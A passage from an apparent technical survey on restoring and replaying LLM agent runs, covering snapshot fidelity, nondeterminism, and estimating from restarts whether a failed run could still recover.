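| DeltaBox, if the frozen copy is no longer in memory | – | 9.29 ms |
| CubeSandbox (snapshot of a virtual machine) | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B (snapshot of a virtual machine) | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |
| Copying the files and repeating the actions | – | 14.2 s |

DeltaBox saves the state while the agent waits for the model's reply, so the agent loses no time. Saving after each of a run's 30 steps would take about a third of a second of work in total, so it is practical to save every step before knowing which one will matter. But DeltaBox does not save the operating system's kernel or files outside the task's repository. An analyst of the column task would therefore have to check that DeltaBox saves both the database server and its data files.

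### When files alone are enough

Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, list conditions under which one can shut down an agent's sandbox (its isolated environment) between two actions and rebuild it later from files. Their aim is to save memory when many agents share a computer, but the same conditions indicate when a snapshot needs no program memory:

- The conversation and the record of progress are stored outside the sandbox.
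- Each action runs as a new process and does not need a background program, open connection, shell session or interpreter left over from an earlier action.
- Everything that later actions need from the sandbox is in designated folders.
- The last action and all the processes it started have ended, and their results are on record.

If a condition fails, or the system cannot confirm it, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox running. The column task fails the second condition because later commands need the database server running. An analyst could shut the server down cleanly before saving its files, but this would also release any lock held by an unfinished migration. If that lock is blocking the agent, the restored state would be easier than the recorded one.

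### Repeating the recorded actions

Replay needs only the recording and a fresh copy of the starting environment, so it can work for runs that nobody prepared for analysis. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GA-Rollback, a system that uses replay to correct errors during a run. One model acts and another reviews each action. If the reviewer finds an error at step t, GA-Rollback resets the environment, repeats the first t − 1 actions and lets the acting model choose again with the reviewer's feedback.

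GA-Rollback raised Qwen2.5-14B's success rate on WebShop from 34.0% to 41.2%. The average task took 115.6 seconds instead of 21.9 and used about six times as many tokens, although much of this increase presumably comes from the reviewing model. The tests covered shopping, household tasks and number puzzles, but not code or other tool use, where actions often take longer and are harder to repeat exactly.

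Replay also takes longer for later steps. Rebuilding the state before step k takes k − 1 actions, so rebuilding the state before every step of a 30-step run takes 435 actions, and doing this 20 times takes 8,700. Replaying the run once and taking a snapshot before each step requires fewer actions.

Commands can replay successfully and still produce a different state. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) discusses a study that rebuilt AppWorld states at 590 points by repeating recorded actions. The study hashed the instructions for rebuilding each state but not the resulting state, so nobody measured whether the rebuilt states matched the originals.

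### How faithful replay was in AppWorld

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured this for 71 failed AppWorld runs, all the failures among 147 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent. The agent acted by writing Python code that called simulated apps. For each failed run, Liu and Lu executed the recorded code unchanged in a fresh copy of AppWorld, without calling the model again.

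They compared two ways of handling randomness. The first used the declared settings and a fixed seed, the number that determines a random-number generator's sequence. The second also reset the generator to this seed before every recorded step. They replayed each run twice in each way, for a total of 284 replays.

A run qualified if both replays matched the recording in printed output, database changes, final verdict and test counts. The table shows how many of the 71 runs qualified under this rule and two looser ones.

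| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

One run exceeded the time limits, so its final state is unknown in both columns.

Login tokens caused most of the mismatches. AppWorld issues a token at each login and chooses its expiry time at random. With the declared settings, 25 replays first differed from the recording in text about token expiry. When Liu and Lu ran the rest of the code anyway, 24 of these replays reached the recorded database changes and verdict. The other was the run that exceeded the time limits. Under the strictest rule, all 41 runs with at most one login qualified in both columns. Of the 30 runs with more logins, one qualified with the declared settings, compared with 27 when the generator was reset.

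The 24 runs show that output can differ even when the final state is the same. Ignoring such differences would still be risky if an analyst restarts the agent, because the agent reads the output and might react to it.

In four other runs, by contrast, the output and verdict matched the recording but the databases did not. The differences were in the phone app's data, including password-reset codes and text messages. An analyst who compared only what the agent had seen would have accepted all four. Different states can easily look the same because a tool's output usually shows only a small part of the environment and a final check tests only what the task requires.

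Two states can differ even when their databases match. One run with 20 logins qualified under both ways of handling randomness, and the rows in its final databases were identical. Liu and Lu then sent the same request for a password-reset code to both copies. Both returned the same response but stored different codes, because their random-number generators were at different positions. Giving both generators the same seed just before the request removed the difference.

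The two copies also differed in their login tokens. The run had received 20 different tokens with the declared settings, but the same token every time when the generator was reset before each step. Liu and Lu ran a short program on each copy that logged out and then tried to use the first token. The copy with 20 tokens had cancelled only the latest one, so it accepted the first and added a row to a playlist table. The other copy had cancelled its only token, so it rejected the request. The databases do not show which tokens have been cancelled, because AppWorld keeps that list in memory.

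The different reset codes are equally valid and need not affect the chance of success, but a rejected token can make a later command fail. Liu and Lu did not measure how often such differences change whether an agent completes its task, and they do not know how the original program handled its random-number generator. Resetting the generator before every step suited these recordings, but it can produce identical random choices where they should be independent, as happened with the repeated token.

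When Liu and Lu exported the databases after AppWorld's final check instead of before it, the two counts of qualifying runs fell from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58. The check had redirected the export to other copies of the databases and left the originals unchanged, so an analyst should save the state before running the check.

These runs all come from one agent and one old version of AppWorld, so the rates may differ elsewhere. Liu and Lu found no mismatch in 12 runs from a function-calling benchmark. They also made a copy of that benchmark's file system that left out the current working directory. The copy passed the state check, but the next command created a file in the wrong folder. Restoring the agent that built its website in the wrong directory from such a copy could remove the error under study or add a new one.

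### Snapshots that omit the random numbers

Snapshots can also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a benchmark whose tools fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. They restored each state five times with the same seed. The five copies always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 0.05, and for 20 when it was 0.20.

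The snapshots omitted the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. The restored copies started the sequence again, so their tools failed at different times. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored this position, all 24 states matched the original run. Replaying the recorded actions from the start also matched fully, because it drew the same random numbers along the way.

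The analyst should compare a restored copy with the original run or with a state rebuilt by replay, not just with other restored copies, since these can all lack the same thing. Comparing only final outcomes would not have revealed the problem here, because the program retried failed tools and the final results agreed in every condition.

### Effects outside the restored environment

Restoring a sandbox does not undo a sent message, a payment or database changes on another company's server. Dong and colleagues note that undoing such changes requires help from the service itself, for example a transaction that it can cancel. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or operator must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or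 acted on the change. Deleting a sent message fails the third requirement if someone has already read it.

Even where exact restoration is possible, it can destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a whole file from a snapshot erased the edits another person had made since. A merge kept those edits if they were in a different paragraph, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

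Analysts can restart a run most safely in an isolated copy with no connection to real services, because 40 restarts could otherwise send 40 real messages. But the copy then needs simulated services, and the verdict on whether the run can recover depends on how well they imitate the real ones. Agents may also issue different tool calls after a restore. ACRFence, a system that Waghmare and Sufi mention, records irreversible effects to limit such retries.

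A restored checkpoint can also conflict with work done after it. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that finds possible meeting times in one subtask and sends invitations in the next. The first subtask turns out to have used outdated calendars. The system can roll back and repeat only that subtask, but the invitations may then refer to a time no longer on the list.

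DART blocks a local rollback if a completed later subtask has used the result, or if the rollback would cross an effect marked as irreversible. When it blocks a rollback, it reruns the whole task. In a scheduling test where a form had already been submitted, restoring a checkpoint with the agent framework LangGraph failed every time. DART found a later checkpoint that was still consistent and succeeded after repeating one action, while starting over took a median of 25.5 actions. An audit of 47 recovery attempts found no unsafe rollbacks among the 35 that DART allowed and no unnecessary blocks among the other 12. However, people had to specify in advance what each subtask reads and produces and which effects are irreversible.

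Yang and colleagues say that rerunning the whole task is always safe. That seems too strong outside a test environment, because a second run could send a second set of invitations.

Restoring the agent's files but leaving a calendar service in its later state can mislead an analyst. The resulting mix of early and late state may never occur in a real run, so the agent's success from there would not show whether it could still recover at the recorded step.

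### Why temperature zero does not ensure identical output

Even from a perfectly restored state, the agent may act differently, because the model has to generate its next actions again. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always choose the token with the highest score, but the text can still differ because the scores can change slightly between runs.

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the sum. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which one the model chooses, and all the later text may then differ.

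Rounding alone does not explain the variation, because the same calculation in the same order can give the same result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an explanation published in 2025 by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because the seed controls only the random choice among tokens, not their scores.

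Another cause is prefix caching, in which a server stores its calculations for the beginning of a text and reuses them when a later text begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending one request at a time, so that batches cannot vary. Reusing stored calculations changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, which can also change the rounding. This can affect a restart because the original run may have built up its history step by step using the cache, while the restart may submit the whole history to a server that has stored none of it.

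Engineers can remove the dependence on batches by rewriting the relevant calculations so that their order is the same for every batch size, as He and colleagues did. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), their version produced identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, but reduced the number of tokens the server could process per second by about 61.5%. The developers of the serving software SGLang later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

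Two newer methods try to reduce this overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text at normal speed, checking it with a fixed calculation and redoing any part that differs, so that the extra computation falls mainly on requests that need identical output. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast calculations but pads batches to controlled sizes, and reports 15–324% more output per second than the approach of He and colleagues.

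All these fixes require control over the server, which customers of a commercial model usually lack. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not get exact repetition from the one hosted model they tried.

### Exact repetition or the same distribution

Exact repetition is useful for checking a restored state: the analyst repeats the recorded actions from that state and looks for any departure from the original run. This works even with a commercial model, since the model does not have to generate the actions again. Exact repetition also matters for questions about a single run, such as whether it would have succeeded if one command had been different and every chance event had stayed the same.

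Estimating the agent's chance of success from a given step requires only that each possible continuation be as likely as it was in the original run. Tools may fail at different moments as long as they fail at the same rate. Repeating a failed run exactly would not help estimate that chance, because it would fail every time.

For the same reason, the analyst should not start every attempt at the same point in the random number sequence. In the column example, a careful migration from s0 works with probability 0.9. If the saved random numbers determine its result, and 20 restarts all begin with this migration, it will succeed in all 20 or fail in all 20. It makes sense to restore the saved point once to check the snapshot, and then to give each attempt a new seed. To compare two contexts, the analyst can run one attempt with each context on the same seed, then use a new seed for the next pair.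 Sharing a seed within each pair usually makes the comparison less noisy.

New seeds cannot correct for other parts of the state that the snapshot is missing. For example, if the snapshot omits the lock that an unfinished migration holds on a table, every restarted agent will find the table unlocked, and the estimated chance of success will be too high however many attempts the analyst runs.

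## Estimating recoverability by rerunning the agent

An analyst who can restore the state and the agent's context after a given step can let the agent continue from there many times and count its successes. The success rate estimates the prefix value V(t), the probability that the agent completes the task when it resumes after step t with the steps it had left. Repeating this along the run produces a curve that starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and, for a failed run, ends at 0. The analyst then looks for the step after which the curve stays near 0.

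Suppose the column agent lists the tables, loses the column in a careless migration and then deletes the backup. Without a step limit, its prefix values are 0.71 at the start, 0.71 after the listing, 0.43 after the migration and 0 after the deletion. The listing leaves the value unchanged, the migration lowers it by 0.29 and the deletion lowers it by 0.43. In any failed run, the falls minus any rises add up to the starting value, so these changes divide the total loss among the steps.

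V(t − 1) is the probability-weighted average of V(t) over everything that could have happened at step t. A fall therefore means the recorded step turned out worse than the agent's average at that point. The curve can also rise, for instance if the agent finds a backup it would usually overlook.

### When every restart fails

If the true prefix value is V, then n independent restarts all fail with probability (1 − V)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of V at which this probability is exactly 5%:

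1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Restarts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Total restarts for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20 |
| 5 | 45% | 100 |
| 8 | 31% | 160 |
| 24 | 12% | 480 |
| 59 | 5% | 1,180 |
| 299 | 1% | 5,980 |

A single success proves that the state was not a dead end, provided that the restored state and the final check were right.

These bounds matter for the common rule that labels a position recoverable if at least one sampled continuation reaches the correct answer. Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026) applied this rule in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, sampling eight continuations from each of 6,346 positions in 636 failed trajectories. Later positions were recoverable less often, and in their fitted model the odds of recoverability fell by a factor of about 13 from the start of a trajectory to its end.

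Under this rule, a position labelled unrecoverable may still have a success rate of up to 31%, and a position with a 5% success rate is labelled recoverable about a third of the time. The trajectories also probably don't involve tool use. The appendix with these results does not name the data set, but the paper's analyses mainly use a small model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these problems, the state is just the text written so far, so nothing outside the context needs restoring.

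*A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026), which also concerns reasoning tasks, shows how much the label depends on the number of attempts. When a Qwen3 model continued from a point where its current answer was wrong, a single continuation corrected the answer in 26.6% of cases, and at least one of four continuations did so in 35.7%. If every point had the same success rate, four attempts would have corrected about 71%, so the chances of recovery must be concentrated in a minority of the points.

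Small samples can also make a state look too promising. One success in eight reruns is a rate of 12.5%, but the 95% lower bound on the true rate is 0.6%. When reruns are few, *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates warning monitors for robots, therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of the success rate instead of the raw fraction.

### Prefix values of failed coding runs

Shen and colleagues measured prefix values on 150 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their main agent used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B and had 100 steps per run. They first ran it eight times on each task. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. They took failed runs only from the 21 tasks on which it succeeded two to six times, so their results concern tasks of medium difficulty for this agent.

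The study rebuilt the states by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh container and comparing the output, return code and changed files with the recording after every step. It ignored harmless differences such as timestamps and dropped a run at the first mismatch of any other kind. Of 94 runs, 70 passed this check, and the study used the 47 of those in which the agent had failed its task. Each restarted agent received the recorded messages with nothing added, a new random seed and the number of steps remaining in the original run's limit.

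They concentrated the restarts where the curve seemed to change:

- They ran eight restarts every five steps up to step 50, and every ten steps after that.
- Where neighbouring values differed by at least 0.25, they tested steps in between to narrow down the fall.
- They raised the number to 32 on both sides of the largest fall they had located.
- At the first tested step with no success, they raised it to 24 and then searched backward for the earliest point of no return.

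Estimating a curve took 331 restarts on average, including extra tests of steps that judges had labelled. The median run had 75 steps, so restarting 59 times at every step would have taken 4,425 restarts.

A step counts as a point of no return only if the 95% upper bound on the prefix value is at most 0.15 at that step and every later one. With no successes in 24 restarts, the bound is 0.10 under Shen and colleagues' approximation and 0.12 under the exact formula above. One success would raise the approximate bound to 0.19, above the 0.15 limit. "No return" therefore means that the agent probably has less than a 15% chance of success.

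Some published values show why this distinction matters. In two runs, the certified point is step 0, before the agent had done anything, although it had solved each of these tasks in two of its eight ordinary runs. It later solved one of the tasks again in 2 of 24 fresh runs. In another run, the certified point is step 76, but the fitted curve falls by about 0.21 at step 98. This fall is possible only if some restarts after step 76 succeeded, so the certificate did not hold for the rest of that run.

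The step with the largest fall, which Shen and colleagues call the decisive step, is even less certain. In 17 of the 47 runs, one fall accounted for at least half of the loss, but in the other 30 the value declined more gradually. Simulated repetitions of the whole procedure found the same decisive step only 28% of the time.

The step limit also shapes the curves. The agent ran out of steps in about 31% of the restarts. For ten runs, the researchers repeated the first round of tests, giving the agent the full 100 steps after each restored state, and the decisive step moved later in four of them. They also built curves for 60 failed runs of a weaker agent based on Qwen3.5-9B. That agent ran out of steps in 58% of the restarts, so "lost" often meant only that the run was lost within the remaining steps.

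### Judges' labels and restart decisions

Four language models, including GPT-6 Astra, also read all 47 failed runs and looked for the first mistake in each. In their 188 answers, they labelled a step 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times. For 107 of the labels (66%), the measured success rate did not fall at the labelled step. The models named the decisive step in only 7 answers.

In one run, the agent had to fix the spacing of figures in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 6 it ran a harmless file search because it had decided that the bug was in a different class from the one it had just read. Its success rate fell from 9 of 32 restarts before this step to 0 of 32 after it. Three of the four judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth marked step 49.

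The 66% figure probably includes some real but small losses. Most labelled steps had 16 restarts on each side, so a true fall from 0.3 to 0.2 would show up as no fall about a third of the time. The judges' failure to name the decisive step is also weaker evidence against them than it seems, because repeating the measurement often doesn't identify the same step. Still, only 9 of the 162 labels marked a large loss, meaning a measured fall of 0.2 or more.

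An operator may care more about when to give up and start again than about where the first mistake occurred. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which a fresh run, limited to the remaining steps, is at least 0.10 more likely to succeed than continuing. They calculated that restarting there would raise the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step a judge labelled lowered the expected success rate by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the judges also flagged mistakes in successful runs.

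The calculation assumes that the rule never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. An operator would also have to know the curve during the run, and measuring it takes hundreds of restarts. The 0.57 is therefore an estimate of what perfect use of the signal would achieve. As a partial check, the researchers started 240 fresh runs, giving them only the number of steps left at the restart points. Of these, 39% succeeded, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. For the weaker agent, the calculated gain was only 0.05.

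### Reducing the number of restarts

Testing each of 20 steps with 59 restarts takes 1,180 restarts. If each restart lasts as long as the rest of the recorded run, the agent makes about 12,400 model calls, compared with 20 in the original run. Each bound still has its own 5% chance of error, so 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold at once requires 117 restarts per step under a simple correction.

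An analyst who only needs to know whether success is possible can stop testing a step at the first success. With a true success rate of 0.3, this takes 3.3 restarts on average. If the agent has this success rate at the first ten steps and no chance of success at the last ten, stopping early reduces the expected total from 1,180 restarts to about 623, nearly all of which are at the last ten steps.

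However, early stopping distorts the estimated success rate. If the true rate is 0.3, an analyst who stops at the first success and divides one by the number of attempts gets 0.52 on average. Fixing the number of restarts in advance is a simpler way to estimate the rate.

Bisection reduces the number of steps to test. The analyst restarts the agent from the middle step of the run, then repeats the test in the later half if any restart succeeds, or in the earlier half if none does. For a 20-step run, the analyst needs to test at most five steps, which takes at most 295 restarts.

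This would be safe if the restarts could show that a value is exactly 0. V(t) is an average over everything that can follow, so if it is 0, every possible continuation also has the value 0, and a recorded run that reaches 0 stays there. But a run can rise again from a value that is only close to 0, and 59 restarts are often too few to distinguish such a value from 0.

Suppose the column agent's run has these prefix values:

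| Steps | What has happened | Prefix value |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | nothing serious | 0.6 |
| 6–12 | the column is lost, and the agent would rarely find the backup | 0.01 |
| 13–16 | the agent has found the backup | 0.6 |
| 17–20 | the agent has deleted the backup | 0 |

Bisection begins at step 10, where there is a 0.55 probability that all 59 restarts fail. If they do, the search moves to the earlier half and places the loss at step 6, although the agent later recovered and only lost the task for good at step 17. A few restarts at regular intervals would prevent this error, since eight restarts after step 15 would almost certainly include a success. Shen and colleagues start with such a survey, and two of their 47 curves contain rises too large to attribute to chance. However, they estimate the decisive step from a fitted curve that can only fall, which flattens these rises.

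### Comparing a changed action with the original

Replacing an action and letting the agent continue can also test whether a different choice would have saved the run, but one attempt proves little. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that fixed a bug after reading a test file but failed in a rerun where it opened the documentation instead. The training method attributes the whole difference in outcome to that choice, but the paper warns that a single pair of continuations cannot establish the cause. If both choices led to success half the time, the outcomes would still differ in half of such pairs.

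In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) have a language model read a failed run and propose a replacement for one action. They restore the state before that action, execute the replacement and let the original agent continue, repeating this for a total of five runs. As a control, they do the same with the agent's original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original.

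In the column example, replacing the listing of tables with another harmless command would give a success rate of 0.71. Repeating the original listing would give the same rate, so the replacement scores 0. Replacing the deletion of the backup with a successful restore raises the success rate from 0 to 0.71, so that replacement scores 0.71.

Canale and Soulis tested this on 62 failed runs from a simulated back office of an online shop. When they chose steps at random and repeated the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a control, a useless diagnosis could have received credit for these successes. When they subtracted the results of a second set of reruns as a control, the score was −0.6 percentage points, close to the expected 0. The best of 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7, had a success rate of 55.8% and a score of 51.3 points.

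This control works better for averages than for single steps. In one run that Canale and Soulis describe in detail, reruns of the original action succeeded 0 out of 5 times at step 34, 3 out of 5 at step 42 and 1 out of 5 at step 43. The agent's prospects may have improved between steps 34 and 42, but the difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.17).

Other controls measure slightly different things. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) compares continuing from an error with rolling it back and then continuing, with the same budget for both. It calls an error recoverable if at least half of the continuations from it succeed, and "irreversible-but-avoidable" if at most a quarter succeed but at least half do after a rollback. All other errors are classed as ambiguous. The label "irreversible-but-avoidable" is misleading here because it can apply even when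 a quarter of the continuations from an error succeed, and such an error is clearly not irreversible.

*PIVOT* (2026) checks the location of an error by restarting the agent at the suspected step and, for comparison, one step later. Restarting at the suspected step often improved the result, but the improvement collapsed in all five test environments with the later restart.

### Steps that only appear to matter

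An analyst can let the agent choose again at one step instead of proposing a better action. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the agent then also makes all later choices again, so an early step can seem important when it is not. In the failed column run, choosing again at the listing step leads to success 71% of the time, because the agent gets a new chance at the migration and the repair.

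Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again still produces a detectable improvement. In the column run, this is the deletion of the backup, where choosing again succeeds 43% of the time; choosing again at later steps doesn't help. The rule uses the same curve as the search for a point of no return, since the success rate after choosing again at step t is V(t − 1). It also has the same weakness, because if a small chance of success persists late in the run, more restarts will make it detectable and move the answer to a later step.

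Causal Agent Replay also deals with failures that need two errors. Suppose a run fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent chooses again. Choosing again from step 1 onward reduces the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Choosing again only at step 2 reduces it to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, more than the total reduction of 0.91.

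The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this double counting. It averages a step's contribution over all the orders in which the steps can be held to their recorded actions. Holding either of the two bad steps to its recorded action raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, and then holding the other raises it to 1. Each step comes first in half of the orders, so each gets (0.21 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.455, and the two shares add up to the total increase of 0.91.

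Shah's program estimated these shares as 0.44 and 0.45, so the calculation works when the causal structure is simple and known. The validation used only such synthetic models and did not include real tools with side effects, where restoring the state is harder and each rerun takes more resources.

### Separating the state from the agent

A prefix value depends on both the restored state and the agent that continues from it. Shen and colleagues found that 81% of the decisive steps only read something, and that in 35 of the 47 runs the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit. Because reading a file does not damage it, most of these steps left the repository as repairable as before and reduced only the agent's chance of repairing it. A different agent, or the same agent without the wrong diagnosis in its context, could often have solved the task from the same files.

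One can separate the two by starting several agents from the same state, as Dokme and colleagues did with their 129 restored errors. On 38 errors from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol corrected nine without help, while the other 11 models corrected none. Rerunning only one of those 11 would have made all 38 errors look unrecoverable.

The researchers also tested whether giving the agents more information helped. Telling them that an earlier action was wrong, or even which one, made little difference. With repair guidance, the number of τ²-bench runs that corrected the error rose from 9 to 54 out of 455. This suggests that many unaided agents failed because they didn't know what to do. Because guidance changes the agent's policy, the higher rate does not apply to the original run.

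In the main study, each model made only one attempt for each combination of error and type of help, and a single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. The results are therefore better for comparing agents across many errors than for judging whether one error is recoverable. Most agents also continued from another model's history, so they might do better or worse after an error of their own.

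Dokme and colleagues searched 30 runs from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, for actions that made an error permanent. To count, an action needed a demonstrated repair just before it and a proof just after it that repair was impossible. They found nine such actions, and each was the erroneous action itself. In 14 other cases, the error could still be repaired at the end of the run. The coding study found gradual declines rather than sudden losses of recoverability, perhaps partly because it measured one agent's chances of recovery rather than whether a repair existed.

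Reruns also produce no model of the environment. They can show that the column agent succeeds 43% of the time from s1, but they can't show how much it would gain by restoring the backup more often, which a fitted chain can. The analyst can apply the 43% to a different database with a lost column only if they have an abstraction that merges the two states and have checked it with the two-history test.

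## Comparing the verdicts on one run and reporting them

The methods can give different verdicts on the same step, either because one is wrong or because they measure different things. A variant of the column example shows both cases. The two runs below and their numbers are invented, and are not runs A and B from the discussion of hashing.

The column holds one yes-or-no flag for each of 12 customers, and the task succeeds only if the renamed column contains all 12 original flags. Each run can last up to 20 steps. At step 4, the agent in run A prints the whole table, so the flags enter its context. The agent in run B prints only the column names. By the end of step 12, both agents have dropped the column and deleted its only backup, and the two runs have identical files and databases. The agent in run A then finds the flags in its context, recreates the column in three steps and succeeds,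 while the agent in run B fails.

### Verdicts on the two runs

In the three-state MDP, both runs are in s2 (column lost, backup gone) and count as dead ends. This is wrong for run A, because its agent can type the flags back in. The MDP has no such action because it is built on the assumption that only the database and its backups can hold the data.

Adding the agent's knowledge to the state corrects this. In run A, the agent's belief puts all the probability on one set of flags. In run B, if nothing suggests which customers said yes, the belief spreads evenly over 2^12 = 4,096 sets. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that the belief contains everything an optimal policy needs from the history. The best policy therefore succeeds with probability 1 in run A. In run B it can only guess before the final check, so it succeeds with probability 1/4,096. Since that probability is not zero, run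 B is not a dead end in the strict sense either.

A hash of the environment gives both runs the same key after step 12, so in a graph like the one by Feng and colleagues, run A's three-step path to success also starts from run B's state. The command that restored the flags in run A would work on run B's database too, but the agent in run B cannot know which flags to write. The verdict "recoverable" is therefore right if any sequence of permitted commands counts, but misleading if the policy can use only what the agent has seen.

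A key that includes the agent's knowledge would separate the runs. *SGR-OPSD* (2026), which presents a training method, uses such a key for household tasks, combining a record of the agent's observations with a hash of facts from the simulator. The key should also include the number of remaining steps. *GraphHCA* (2026) notes that merging repeated visits to a state discards their position in time, and compensates by discounting longer paths. Discounting works for ranking actions, but the discounted value is no longer a probability of success.

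With the full history as the key, the two runs share no states from step 4 onward. If these are the only recordings, run B has no path to success from that point. This roughly matches the agent's real prospects at step 12, but at step 4 the column and its backup still existed and nothing had gone wrong.

Fitting a chain requires more recordings. Suppose that 40 recorded runs lose both the column and the backup. Of the 20 runs with the flags in context, 12 succeed, and of the 20 without them, none do. A chain with one state for "column and backup gone" gives that state the value 12/40 = 0.30. The 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.45, which excludes the success rates of both groups, 0.60 and 0. A predicate for whether the flags are in context would separate the groups, but someone has to think of adding it.

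The same omission can occur when the agent defines the states. In Jeong and colleagues' framework, the two runs have the same state and remaining plan unless one of the agent's statements mentions the flags' values.

Finally, the analyst restores each run after step 12, including its context, and restarts the agent 20 times from each. The agent succeeds 12 times from run A, a rate of 60% with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. It never succeeds from run B, where the upper bound is 14%. Because the databases are identical, the difference must come from the contexts. If the analyst had restored only the database and started an agent with an empty context, run A would have looked as hopeless as run B.

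More restarts would hardly help decide whether recovery from run B is strictly impossible. Even if the agent guessed the flags every time, the analyst would need about 12,300 restarts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

### What each method assumes and costs

| Method | What it treats as the state | Whose policy it describes | Typical error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built MDP | conditions the analyst lists | the best policy over the listed actions, or one specified agent | a missing fact or action reverses the verdict | the analyst's time, and transition probabilities from elsewhere |
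| Hash of the environment | files and databases after canonicalisation | any policy able to follow a recorded path | false recovery if the agents know different things, false dead end if recordings are few | little computation once recordings exist |
| Hash of the full history | everything the agent has seen and done | the recorded agent | false dead ends in failed runs | little computation, but almost no shared evidence |
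| Fitted chain | answers to chosen questions, or clusters of steps | the recorded agent, averaged over merged situations | one value for situations with different prospects | 30 runs per task for Wang and colleagues, far more for their guarantee |
| Agent's own statements | statements the agent has confirmed | an agent that works by this procedure | misses damage that no statement mentions | extra model calls at each step |
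| Program that computes the state | a short summary of the history | an agent that reads only the summary | drops facts that matter only after rare errors | many trial runs during the search |
| Restarts from a restored state | the restored environment and context | the restarted agent, within its remaining steps | "never succeeded" taken to mean "impossible" | 331 restarts per curve for Shen and colleagues |

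Restarts need the most computation, so it makes sense to look for recorded paths to success first and restart only from steps that have none.

### What a claim should state

The word "unrecoverable" could describe run B under several of these methods, with a different meaning each time. A reader can tell which meaning applies if the claim comes with seven pieces of information. For run B they might look like this:

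| Item | Entry for run B after step 12 |
|---|---|
| Goal test | the renamed column holds all 12 original flags, checked once at the end |
| Policy class | the original agent with its own tools and 8 remaining steps, without outside help |
| Contents of the state | database server, files, full context and remaining steps |
| Merging rule and its checks | no merging, since run A has the same database but a different success rate |
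| Fidelity of restoration | replayed commands gave the recorded output and the same database contents |
| Restarts | 0 of 20 succeeded, 95% upper bound 14% |
| Model version | exact model, prompt, harness and sampling settings, with the test date |

These entries support the claim that this agent was unlikely to recover by itself. The argument about guessing supports the stronger claim that no policy limited to what the agent in run B has seen can succeed more often than once in 4,096 tries. Neither supports the claim that success was impossible.

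The analyst should check that the goal test always gives the same result for the same final state. Shen and colleagues evaluated 46 code changes a second time and got the same results. If a claim relies on merged states, the analyst should report the key or similarity threshold used to merge them and the results of any two-history tests. The key must not include the run's outcome, because failed runs could then never share a state with successful ones. *SGR-OPSD* excludes correct answers and reward labels from its keys.

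Restoration also affects which runs the analysis includes. The runs that Shen and colleagues could not replay contained printed values that changed between executions, so their results mostly cover runs with repeatable output. The report should state how many runs dropped out and why. It also helps to restart the agent from step 0 and compare the result with its ordinary success rate. Shen and colleagues did this for five runs and found no significant difference, but with only eight ordinary runs per task, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

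The reported number of restarts should include those the analyst discarded. In the same study, a memory monitor killed processes in some restarts, and the researchers excluded and reran 178. Most came from one task in which the obvious wrong repair creates an endless loop. Replacing such restarts can only raise the estimated success rate, because many would have failed. Small samples are another reason to give an interval. When the researchers repeated sets of eight restarts at 30 points, the median difference in success rate was 0, but the largest was 0.38.

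### A proposed standard for claims about causes

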